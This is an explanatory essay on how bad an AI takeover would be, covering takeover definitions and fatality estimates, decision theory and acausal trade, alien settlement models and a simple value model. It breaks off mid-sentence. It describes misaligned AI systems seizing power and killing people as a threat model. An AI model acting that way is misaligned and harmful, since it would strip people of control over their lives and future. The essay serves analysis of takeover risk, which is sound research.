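# Aliens, acausal trade and simulations in judging how bad an AI takeover would be

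## What is being compared when an AI takeover is called bad?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize the power that people now hold and use it for their own ends. Writers on AI safety argue about how likely a takeover is and how bad it would be. The debate over how bad it would be includes questions such as whether aliens exist and whether two parties who can never meet can still make a deal.

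A misaligned AI is one whose aims go seriously against what its developers intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power that anyone from Earth holds, without getting it through deals they keep. This wording follows *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. It would not count as a takeover if people sold the asteroid belt to AIs in return for medical cures and the cures arrived, or if generals staged a coup using AIs that obey them. A takeover also doesn't have to kill anyone to meet the definition. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, averaged over the ways it might go, and puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25%. The notes present these figures as rough personal estimates.

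The reachable universe is the matter and energy that a civilization leaving Earth could ever reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is speeding up, so light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the edge at 16.5 billion light years and counts about 20 billion galaxies inside it, less than 5% of those that astronomers can now observe. These figures are for travel at the speed of light. Ships limited to a tenth of that speed would get a tenth as far in every direction, and so would reach only a thousandth of the matter. The figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the acceleration, stays constant.

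### Two losses

A takeover might kill the people alive now or leave them powerless. It also threatens control over how those 20 billion galaxies are used. The two are easy to confuse because people usually picture a takeover in which everyone dies and the AIs expand into space.

They don't always go together, though. Suppose an AI keeps every living person safe and comfortable on Earth but turns the rest of the reachable universe into something worthless. Nobody has died, but nearly everything that people might have done out there is lost. An AI could also kill everyone and then, by luck, build a civilization as good as any that humans would have built. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, makes the related point that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for "existential catastrophe", the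 permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. For example, a stable worldwide tyranny could cause that loss even if humanity survived.

Philosophers call these two ways of counting person-affecting and impersonal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also considers all the future generations who may or may not come to exist. He analyses only the person-affecting side and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including aliens, simulations and trade between superintelligences. He thinks these are relevant and important but harder to analyse.

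### Bad compared with what?

The size of a loss depends on what would have happened otherwise, which this report calls the comparison case. Even the loss from deaths depends on it. Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left in a world that never builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He supposes that with a well-behaved superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a takeover killed everybody, the average person would therefore lose about 40 years by the first comparison and about 1,400 by the second. Because this gap is so wide, launching superintelligence lengthens expected life in his simplest model as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97%.

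Three comparison cases matter for the reachable universe. The first is lasting human control, in which people, or successors they would be glad to have, decide what happens to the galaxies. The second is extinction with no successor from Earth, in which humanity dies out and nothing else from this planet ever leaves it. The third is settlement of the same space by aliens.

How bad a takeover looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that the reachable universe is worth 100 under lasting human control, 40 under aliens, 10 under a misaligned AI, and 0 if it stays empty. A takeover then loses 90 compared with human control and 30 compared with alien settlement, but gains 10 compared with an empty universe. Anyone who thinks the AI would fill space with suffering would replace the 10 with a negative number, making the takeover worse than an empty universe too.

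If humans died out, aliens or another species from Earth might settle space instead. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if nothing from Earth did, though that figure depends on contested models of alien settlement. It also gives better than even odds that another species would rebuild a civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If both chances are one half, space stays empty only one time in four. If the replacements were also as good as humans, preventing human extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears, which is the essay's own illustrative figure.

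A takeover is even less like an empty universe, since the AIs would probably go on to build a growing civilization of their own. So someone who calls a takeover bad in the long run has to hold that this civilization would be worse than a human-controlled one, not just that some civilization is better than none. Forethought expects most readers to agree that the AI civilization would be worse, but adds that people who feel able to judge this should not claim to have no idea whether a future under American or Chinese dominance would be better.

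### Counting value

Nobody knows what would happen without a takeover, so most writers on this subject use expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Using the earlier invented numbers, if there is a 60% chance of lasting human control without a takeover, a 20% chance of alien settlement and a 20% chance of emptiness, the expected value is 60 + 8 + 0 = 68. A takeover, valued at 10, would be worse by 58.

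Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses gambles to define how good a future is, with extinction at zero. One future is more than twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better one and near-term extinction beats a guarantee of the other. This would be true, for example, of a future worth 100 and another worth 40.

People disagree widely about how much scale matters. On a proportional view (the literature says "linear"), twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. With 20 billion galaxies available, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Forethought tests this view with a choice between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble. The utopia has a hundred billion happy people in the solar system. The gamble has a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect future on the largest scale, and otherwise ends in extinction.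 On the proportional view, the gamble is far better, because a 0.001% chance of filling 20 billion galaxies is worth about as much as filling 200,000 for certain. Many people find this conclusion fanatical, which is one reason to think that extra resources add less and less value, perhaps up to a ceiling.

As a toy illustration of the effect, suppose *R* galaxies are worth *R*/(*R* + 1) of all possible value. One galaxy then gives half of that value, and 99 galaxies give 99%. Losing half of the reachable universe reduces the value by less than one part in ten billion, whereas on the proportional view it reduces the value by half.

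If the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, most of which lies far beyond anyone's reach from Earth, then humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over so small a change, so in practice this view is proportional. Diminishing value changes the answer only if it applies to the difference humanity makes, and Forethought finds views of that kind hard to defend. The same distinction applies to an AI's own aims. An AI that values galaxies in proportion to their number values the last one as much as the first, while an AI that is nearly satisfied might give up a star in exchange for very little.

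### Newcomb's problem

Understanding how distant parties might influence an AI also requires some decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a very good record has already guessed the player's choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the player to take that box alone. She has since left and can no longer change what the boxes hold.

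Under causal decision theory, the player should choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box. Whether it is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so by this theory the player should take both.

Evidential decision theory tells the player to choose the act that would be the best news about how the world is. Learning that one had left the $1,000 behind would be excellent news, since it would mean the million is probably there. So take one box. With *p* for the chance that the predictor is right, the expected winnings are:

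- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two amounts are equal, at $500,500, when *p* is 50.05%, and above that taking one box has the higher expected payoff. A predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough because the prize she controls is a thousand times the prize the player gives up.

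Functional decision theory also takes one box, for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tell the agent to choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. A good predictor has a working model of the player in her head. The player and the model are like two calculators on opposite sides of the globe given the same sum, and it makes no sense to imagine one of them answering differently from the other. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, set out the theory for professional philosophers in *The Journal of Philosophy*. (Updateless decision theory, which also turns up in this literature, is a close relative.)

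The evidential and functional theories disagree in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from older work, in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Evidential decision theory, in its standard form, recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. The causal and functional theories both recommend smoking, since the lesion is not modelling anyone's decision. The same distinction applies to the 50.05% threshold. The functional theory recommends taking one box if the predictor beats chance by modelling how the player decides, but both boxes if she does it only by noticing that people from the player's home town tend to be one-boxers.

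Defenders of causal decision theory do not accept that one-boxing is rational just because one-boxers end up richer. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues on their behalf that the rational choice, taking both boxes, guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, and that the puzzle pays people to be irrational. One could also invent a predictor who rewards people for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what players decide, not how they decide it, and that anyone can take one box. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and how an AI would reason is a separate question.

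### Trade without contact

Acausal trade resembles Newcomb's problem, except that both sides want something rather than only one. It is an exchange between agents who cannot affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The Alignment Forum's entry on *acausal trade* gives an example of two agents who can never exchange signals. One has goals that need mostly time, and the other has goals that need mostly space. Each lives where the resource it needs is scarce and the resource the other needs is plentiful.

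In a numerical example, each agent can use its own region to make either 1 unit of what it wants or 10 units of what the other wants. Each ends up with 1 unit if both serve themselves and 10 if they serve each other. A causal decision theorist serves itself, since nothing it does can cause the other agent to return the favour. For an agent that treats its choice as linked to the other's, the calculation resembles the one in Newcomb's problem. If *p* is the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, serving the other gives an expected 10*p* units and serving itself gives 1 + 10(1 − *p*), so serving the other is better once *p* exceeds 55%.

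That assumes the other agent exists. If it exists only with probability *e*, the trade is worthwhile when 10*e*(2*p* − 1) is greater than 1. Even with perfect prediction (*p* = 1), the other agent must be more than 10% likely to exist.

The parties to an acausal trade have no contact, so a cheat has no reputation to lose, and no court or army can enforce the deal. The usual reply is that a good enough predictor will foresee even a last-minute betrayal and withhold its own side of the deal. This reply is weaker when the prediction is less accurate. An agent that can predict its partner also has no reason to return a favour that the partner would have done regardless. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) similarly points out that it would be foolish to cooperate without contact with a causal decision theorist, who would not return the favour.

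The argument that partners exist depends on the size of the universe. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues that a very large or infinite universe probably holds vast numbers of civilizations. Some would contain agents so similar to humans that human choices are evidence about theirs. If their goals differ from human goals, the two sides have something to trade.

Two claims need examining. The first is that aliens would settle much of the reachable universe whatever happens on Earth, which would change how much could be lost there in a takeover. The second is that distant parties, whether survivors in other histories, the builders of simulations or aliens, might give a misaligned AI a reason to spare people. This second claim mostly concerns deaths on Earth.

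## Would aliens settle the space that Earth's civilization would otherwise take?

An expanding civilization is one that settles space far beyond its home, whether it is biological or AI. If such civilizations are common, aliens will eventually hold most of the reachable universe even if nobody leaves Earth. If they are very rare, most of it will stay empty unless somebody from Earth settles it. Published estimates range from near certainty that humanity is alone to near certainty that it isn't. Astronomy explains part of this disagreement, but much of it comes from a philosophical dispute over whether one's own existence is evidence that life is common.

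### What an empty sky shows

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions where everybody was. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in something like 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, so aliens would have had plenty of time to reach Earth. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, and how long a detectable civilization lasts. Most published estimates exceed 100 civilizations, which is why the absence of any sign of them came to look like a paradox.

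Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attribute the paradox to multiplying single best guesses. Suppose nine factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Multiplying the best guess for each, 0.1, gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the probability of an empty galaxy is then less than one in 10⁴³. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product very small.

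The real uncertainty is far wider than in the toy case. Nobody knows how often chemistry turns into life, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that the plausible rates span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Their full model gives an average of 27 million civilizations in the Milky Way but a median of only 0.32. The scenarios in which life starts easily produce the huge average, while in about half of the scenarios there is nobody else. They then adjust the result for different things that astronomers have failed to find:

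| Evidence taken into account | Chance of being alone in the Milky Way | Chance of being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in an infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers in this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

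The bottom row applies here. Anyone who thinks aliens could spread across millions of galaxies must also think they could have spread across this one, so their absence is strong evidence that they are rare. The table covers civilizations that exist now, and settlers who appear billions of years from now could still take space. But if the bottom row is right, its median is about one civilization per 10³⁴ galaxies, and the extra time would hardly change the odds.

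### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from a different puzzle, why humanity appeared so early, and reach the opposite conclusion. Their answer involves "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, prevent newcomers like humanity from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

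The argument builds on an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Carter supposed that evolution must pass through a series of "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average and the planet offers a much shorter time *T*, the chance of completing it is about *T*/*a*. For *n* such steps in a row, the chance is about

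*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ)

The denominator is fixed, so the chance rises as time to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization, and one that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely.

On planets that complete all their hard steps, the steps take the same time on average, however unequal their difficulty, because only the lucky planets finish in time. If there are *n* steps and *T* is the total time available, each step averages *T*/(*n* + 1), and so does the time left over at the end. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate the number of steps on Earth. Of the roughly 5.4 billion years available on Earth, 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about 3.9 steps. Life seems to have taken only 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5. These estimates differ widely. Hanson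 and colleagues take 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. Researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 to model cancer, where a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations.

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times longer. If planets around those stars stay habitable, the power law makes them far more likely to produce civilizations. Nearly all civilizations should then appear in the far future, which makes it puzzling that ours is already here. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

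Their explanation is that if expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, a civilization like humanity's can arise only before they do. None would then arise in the far future, so humanity's early date would no longer seem strange.

The model has only three numbers to fit. Hanson and colleagues estimate the power *n* from Earth's history. To estimate the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, they treat today as a typical date for one to start, because humanity might start one within about ten million years. This reasoning doesn't require that humanity ever does so, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they feel able to jump, without jumping.

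We can estimate the third number, the speed of expansion, from the fact that nobody has seen a region of the sky altered by aliens. If aliens expanded slowly, such regions would look much larger than the full moon. If they expanded very fast, they would arrive soon after their light did, so hardly anyone would see them coming. The model therefore strongly disfavours speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

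With these numbers, expanding civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach of Earth, so several hundred to 200,000 civilizations would share that space. Humanity's descendants would meet their neighbours in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The middle half of the simulated outcomes runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, and from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years with twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, gives a distance on the order of a billion light years, following earlier modelling by the physicist S. Jay Olson.

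### Are the steps hard, and would anyone see the aliens?

Carter noticed that humans took about half of the Sun's lifetime to evolve, which is a coincidence because evolution has no obvious connection to how long stars burn. If evolution were normally quick, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger, and Carter could think of no reason for the delay. He concluded that evolution is normally very slow and happened, by luck, to be faster on Earth.

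*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) proposes that humans appeared late because Earth became habitable for them late. In this account, Earth's surface was at first hostile to humans and to some of the earlier evolutionary stages they depend on. Windows of habitability then opened one after another, at times set by geological change.

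Much of the case for hard steps rests on events that seem to have happened only once. The five favourite candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 separate times, so nobody thinks they were a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that an innovation can survive in only one lineage without being improbable. For instance, several lineages might have made the same innovation, and all but one died out. They grant that the five candidates are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, about 0.84 billion years apart, as Carter's model predicts. They say they have not falsified his model but have proposed a testable alternative.

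If the rival account is correct, the power law fails and we should expect far fewer latecomers. Humanity would no longer look so early, so the deadline argument would lose its premise. This would undermine one argument for expanding aliens, but it wouldn't make aliens rarer and isn't an argument against them. If any planet with the right history probably produces something like humans, the empty sky becomes harder to explain, unless such histories are rare.

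*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) remarks that this criticism has reduced the impact of the grabby aliens model. The paper limits its own model to three parameters, on the view that every extra assumption gives critics something else to attack.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions a different assumption, that expanding civilizations are easy to see. Astronomers have searched infrared data for galaxies whose starlight mostly comes back out as waste heat, and found no obvious cases. This is evidence against civilizations that consume most of a galaxy's light, but much weaker evidence against ones that spread widely and use little of it, which would still compete for space. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. If people would at least notice living inside an alien region, most of their model still holds, but the absence of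 visible aliens can no longer be used to determine how fast civilizations expand.

### Is your own existence evidence that life is common?

Sandberg and colleagues argue that humanity is probably alone, while Hanson and colleagues argue that it is surrounded by alien civilizations. Anthropic reasoning, the study of what to conclude from the fact that one exists to ask the question, explains much of the disagreement.

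Suppose it is equally likely that a vast region of space contains one civilization that sees what humanity sees, because life is rare, or 1,000 of them, because life is common. Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers, which makes the second hypothesis 1,000 times as likely as the first. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, within some chosen group called the reference class. The odds then stay even if civilizations like humanity's make up the same fraction of the reference class under both hypotheses.

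Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, combines the self-indication assumption with the empty sky, and the two pull in opposite directions. A simplified version shows how. Let *x* be the number of expanding civilizations that should, on average, have reached the Milky Way by now. The number of civilizations in humanity's position grows in proportion to *x*, but the chance that the galaxy is still free of visitors falls as e⁻ˣ. So the weight on each value of *x* is

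*x* × e⁻ˣ

This is largest at *x* = 1, where it equals about 0.37. At *x* = 0.001 it is about 0.001, because there are few observers. At *x* = 20 it is about 0.00000004, because visitors would almost certainly have come. If every order of magnitude started out equally likely, the estimated density of aliens is close to the highest that is consistent with an empty galaxy. This is why Finnveden's results barely depend on the starting assumptions, provided these leave some probability near that density.

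The conclusion may hold even for someone who rejects the self-indication assumption. On evidential, functional and updateless decision theories, a person choosing on Earth in effect also chooses for every exact copy of themselves. The choice matters more in a universe with more copies, so the factor of 1,000 applies to importance instead of probability. Finnveden expects this approach, called anthropic decision theory, to recommend the same acts as the self-indication assumption for someone who adds up value across civilizations.

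A commenter on Finnveden's post pointed out an exception involving two hypotheses. The first is that life is certain on Earth and absent everywhere else, and the second is that every planet has a 50% chance of life. The self-indication assumption favours the first by two to one, because life on Earth is certain under that hypothesis. Anthropic decision theory favours the second, because it also counts beings who reason like humans on planets unlike Earth.

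Cook (2022), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, ran these rules side by side. His simulation has eight unknowns, among them the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, and how fast civilizations expand. He starts from three sets of assumptions about how easily life arises. The results below give the chance of being alone in the observable universe, given that astronomers see no expanding civilization:

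| Rule | Life hard | Middle | Life easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, average welfare | 94% | 89% | 70% |
| Self-sampling assumption, among civilizations not yet expanding | 92% | 85% | 64% |

The figures for anthropic decision theory are betting weights, which measure how far someone should act as if humanity were alone, whatever that person believes. A person who cares about average welfare bets that humanity is alone because one civilization can hardly change the average in a crowded universe.

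For these inputs, the choice of rule matters much more than the biology. Changing the biology (reading across a row) changes the answer by at most 28 percentage points, while changing the rule (reading down a column) takes it from almost nothing to 64% or more.

The bottom row is awkward for the grabby aliens model, because Cook says Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption, yet his version of the calculation favours an empty universe under that assumption. Humanity's date could look typical because aliens impose a deadline, or because planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. The second explanation usually wins in Cook's simulation. If such planets certainly can support advanced life, he adds, the self-sampling result shifts towards expanding aliens. Many of these stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim, and nobody yet knows whether complex life could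 survive around them, though astronomers could find out.

Cook also suspects that the original argument errs by switching between two comparisons. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they call humanity early by comparing it with civilizations everywhere. Humanity isn't particularly early if the first comparison is used throughout. If the second is used throughout, humanity's early date is itself evidence that there are few hard steps or that no planet stays habitable for very long, and either would explain away the puzzle of why humanity is early. Hanson called Cook's analysis impressive and replied to the criticism in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

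The self-indication assumption also favours universes full of young civilizations that never expand, since expanders take up room in which more observers like humans could have lived. In the simulated world that best fits humanity's observations, Cook finds that only about 2.5% of civilizations expand, which suggests that humanity's own chances of expanding are low. Finnveden sets aside the scenarios in which almost nobody can expand, because nothing people do on Earth would affect distant galaxies in those cases.

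### The recovered share

The recovered share is the fraction of the space an Earth-born civilization would have held that aliens would take if nothing expanded from Earth. Estimating it requires a model of which civilization would reach each region first.

Finnveden simulated a sphere of about 400 billion galaxies, represented by 100,000 random points, from the Big Bang to 60 billion years after it. In the simulation, civilizations appear at random, spread at 80% of the speed of light, and keep whatever they reach first. He then compared the aliens' arrival times with those of settlers leaving Earth about now. On average across the possible densities of aliens, with the weighting for copies included, aliens would already hold 95% of the reachable universe when Earth's settlers arrived. Of the remaining 5%, aliens would eventually have taken 64% if Earth's settlers had never come, and 36%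 would have stayed empty.

A forum discussion quotes Finnveden as saying that "around 70%" of the remainder would go to other civilizations and 30% would stay empty. The quotation matches the summary of Finnveden's post, but the results section gives 64% and 36%, which are the figures to use in calculations.

Settlers travelling at 80% of light speed can reach about half as much matter as light can (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), or about 10 billion galaxies on Ord's count. The division then looks like this:

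- Earth's civilization would hold 5%, or about 500 million galaxies.
- Aliens would recover 64% of those, or about 320 million (3.2% of the reachable universe).
- The other 36%, about 180 million, would stay empty (1.8% of the reachable universe).

Only the last of these is lost to everyone if nothing leaves Earth. The recovered share excludes the 95%, since Earth's settlers would have arrived too late for it anyway.

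The 64% is fairly robust within this kind of model. It falls to 51% if ships start at 80% of light speed and can't speed up again on the way. It falls to 49% if habitable planets formed early and civilizations develop quickly on them, and rises to 81% if both happen late. The results also vary widely with the density of aliens. At the median density, Earth's settlers get only 0.5% of their reachable space, and aliens would otherwise take nearly all of that. The 5% average comes mostly from scenarios with fewer aliens, where more space is available.

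Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, turned the idea into a principle for decisions, the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. Under this principle, people should assume that expanding civilizations will claim most of humanity's potential resources whether or not humanity expands. Later in the same series, he estimated that other civilizations would recover 64% of those resources on conservative assumptions and 84% as a best guess.

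The 64% is Finnveden's 36% subtracted from 100%. The 84% comes from Cook's graph of how much of an Earth-born civilization's territory nobody else would reach. Riché estimated the average from the graph, getting 18% by eye and 16% by counting pixels to measure the areas. Subtracting the 16% from 100% gives 84%, though "around 80%" better reflects the precision of this method. Any errors in the underlying models would affect both estimates.

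Riché weights each possible universe by the number of humanity's copies in it and by how much territory each copy's civilization would get. Dropping the second weighting raises the best guess to 90%. Two of Cook's simulated worlds show why. The world that best fits the self-indication assumption has about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and Earth's civilization gets around 0.1% of the space it could influence. The world that matters most to someone maximizing total welfare has only about 150 such civilizations, and Earth's gets about half of the volume it could have reached alone. Decisions on Earth matter more in the emptier world, and a larger part of the territory Earth's civilization would take there would otherwise go unclaimed.

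### Why the result fails under pure causal decision theory

A causal decision theorist cannot affect copies elsewhere, so leaves them out of the calculation. Riché finds that the recovered share is then at most 1% on Finnveden's starting assumptions and at most 50% on Cook's.

An invented example shows how the same beliefs can give such different answers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that humanity is alone and a 40% chance that the universe is crowded. If humanity is alone, its civilization gets everything in reach, and aliens would recover none of it. If the universe is crowded, humanity's civilization gets 5% of what is in reach, and aliens would recover nine tenths of that share.

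Without copies, humanity's expected holding is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 5% = 62% of the reachable universe. The expected amount recovered is 0.4 × 5% × 0.9 = 1.8% of the reachable universe, or about 3% of that holding. The crowded case has little effect on the result because humanity gets so little in it.

If the crowded universe instead contains 1,000 times as many copies of humanity, and the assumptions about the aliens stay the same, the crowded case counts for 1,000 times as much. The holding becomes 60 + 2,000 = 2,060 and the amount recovered becomes 1,800, so the recovered share is about 87%.

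The hypothesis can hold without evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption also gives the crowded case 1,000 times more weight in their beliefs about the world, and arrives at the same 87%. The hypothesis fails for people who reject both ways of counting copies.

Riché suggests that someone unsure which theory is right may still have reason to follow the evidential answer, because a choice that settles what vast numbers of copies do has far higher stakes than one that affects a single Earth. This reasoning favors the theory with the highest stakes almost regardless of how plausible it is. Someone who instead splits their confidence evenly and averages 64% with 1% gets a recovered share of about a third.

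### Later species, dying stars and Ord's doubts

The recovered share counts only aliens, but another species from Earth might also replace humanity, since the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. If the chance of that is 50%, and the new species would take everything that aliens left, the share of humanity's territory that somebody eventually settles rises from 64% to 82%, or from 84% to 92%. For anyone who ignores copies, the increase is larger, from nearly zero to about half, because a second species from Earth could settle even a universe with no aliens.

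The delay would reduce the space a civilization could reach. Finnveden calculates that a civilization starting ten billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume available to one starting today. If the volume shrinks at a constant rate, it loses a little under a fifth of what remains every billion years.

It would be inconsistent to rely on the hard-steps argument for aliens but ignore it when judging whether another intelligent species would replace humans on Earth. Most lists of hard steps include the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. If that step is so improbable, a second intelligent species is unlikely to appear in the time Earth has left, even with other mammals around to start from. If Mills and colleagues are right that the step isn't hard, a replacement is much more plausible, but the grabby aliens model loses its main support.

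Some stars would also burn out before aliens reached them. Riché guesses that aliens might arrive anywhere from 0 to 40 billion years after Earth's settlers would have, and a star like the Sun lasts only about 10 billion. But red dwarfs last far longer, and an advanced civilization might get most of its energy from gas or from something more exotic than stars. Riché puts rough probabilities on these possibilities and estimates an average loss of 6%, which lowers his best guess from 84% to 79% and the conservative figure from 64% to 60%. He describes these guesses as speculative, but the loss would have to be many times larger to change the overall conclusion.

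Ord also thinks it more likely that humanity is alone in the part of the universe it can affect, as he wrote in a 2023 reply to the philosopher William MacAskill that Riché quotes. He still called a crowded universe "still quite a plausible possibility" and considered some versions of it worth analysing. His view fits the 85% chance of being alone that he, Sandberg and Drexler reached from the absence of settlers. It is hard to reconcile with the self-indication assumption, under which Cook's simulation puts that chance below one in a thousand.

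The first calculation above applies to someone who shares Ord's view and does not count copies, and it gives a recovered share of a few percent. But someone can agree with Ord about the odds and still act on Riché's 84%, because anthropic decision theory changes only how much a choice counts if humanity is not alone, not the probability that it is alone.

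## Do expanding aliens make a takeover matter less?

Expanding aliens do little to make an AI takeover matter less, because an AI that expands takes space away from aliens as well as from people. They do make human extinction matter less if they would settle most of the space that an Earth-born civilization would have held and do something worthwhile with it.

### A model with five numbers

Suppose an Earth-born civilization would hold *R* units of space, and aliens would recover a share *r* of them if nothing expanded from Earth. Each unit is worth *h* under human control, *m* under a misaligned AI and *a* under aliens. In the long run those *R* units are worth:

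- *Rh* if humans keep control and expand
- *Rm* if a misaligned AI takes over and expands
- *rRa* if humanity dies out and nothing expands from Earth

Compared with human control, a takeover loses *R*(*h* − *m*), which does not depend on the recovered share *r*. Extinction loses *R*(*h* − *ra*), which shrinks as *r* grows if alien settlement has positive value.

The first row below uses invented values of *R* = 100, *h* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.05, and Riché's best guess of 0.84 for *r*. Each of the other rows changes one of these values.

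| Case | Human control | AI takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100 | 5 | 42 |
| No aliens (*r* = 0) | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Aliens no better than the AI (*a* = *m*) | 100 | 5 | 4.2 |

The takeover destroys 95 units of value in every row, while extinction destroys 58, 100 and 95.8. With the first row's aliens, the takeover destroys 37 units that would have survived human extinction. In the last row the two disasters are almost equally bad, because neither the AI nor the aliens would do much good with the space.

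More generally, a takeover is worse than extinction in the long run whenever *m* is less than *ra*. With the starting numbers, *ra* is 0.42, so even a takeover by an AI that produced 40% as much value as humans would be worse than extinction. This calculation leaves out the people alive today, who would all die in an extinction but might not all die in a takeover.

The argument that aliens make extinction matter less does not carry over to a takeover by an expanding AI. Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it destroys the whole future. Tabarrok replies that if morally valuable aliens would fill the space anyway, that step loses most of its importance.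 He concludes that people who care about the far future should then be more willing to gamble on technologies like AI and biotechnology, which could destroy humanity or make it flourish. But the two technologies differ in how much a failure would destroy. In the example, an engineered plague that kills everyone leaves 42 units, while an expanding AI leaves 5. Commenters under Tabarrok's essay also noted that a misaligned AI would threaten the aliens too.

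### Smaller shares, and AIs that stay at home

The model holds *R* fixed, but aliens also shrink *R*. Finnveden estimates that Earth's settlers would get, on average, 5% of the space they could have reached in an empty universe. If all of that space is worth 100 units under human control, the share left in a crowded universe is worth 5, and a takeover reduces the value by 4.75 units instead of 95. In this sense, aliens make a takeover matter less by a factor of 20.

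That factor applies equally to extinction and to any action that affects how distant galaxies are used, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. It does matter when comparing them with losses that don't depend on *R*, such as the deaths of people now alive. Even then, the far future may still matter most to someone who values space in proportion to its size. William Kiely, replying to Tabarrok, pointed out that an advanced civilization could create far more within the solar system alone than people now create on Earth each year. A crowded universe also contains more Earths facing the same choice, which makes up for some or all of the shrinkage for someone who counts copies of humanity.

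The model also assumes that the AI expands. If it does so only with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the space to aliens, a takeover is worth

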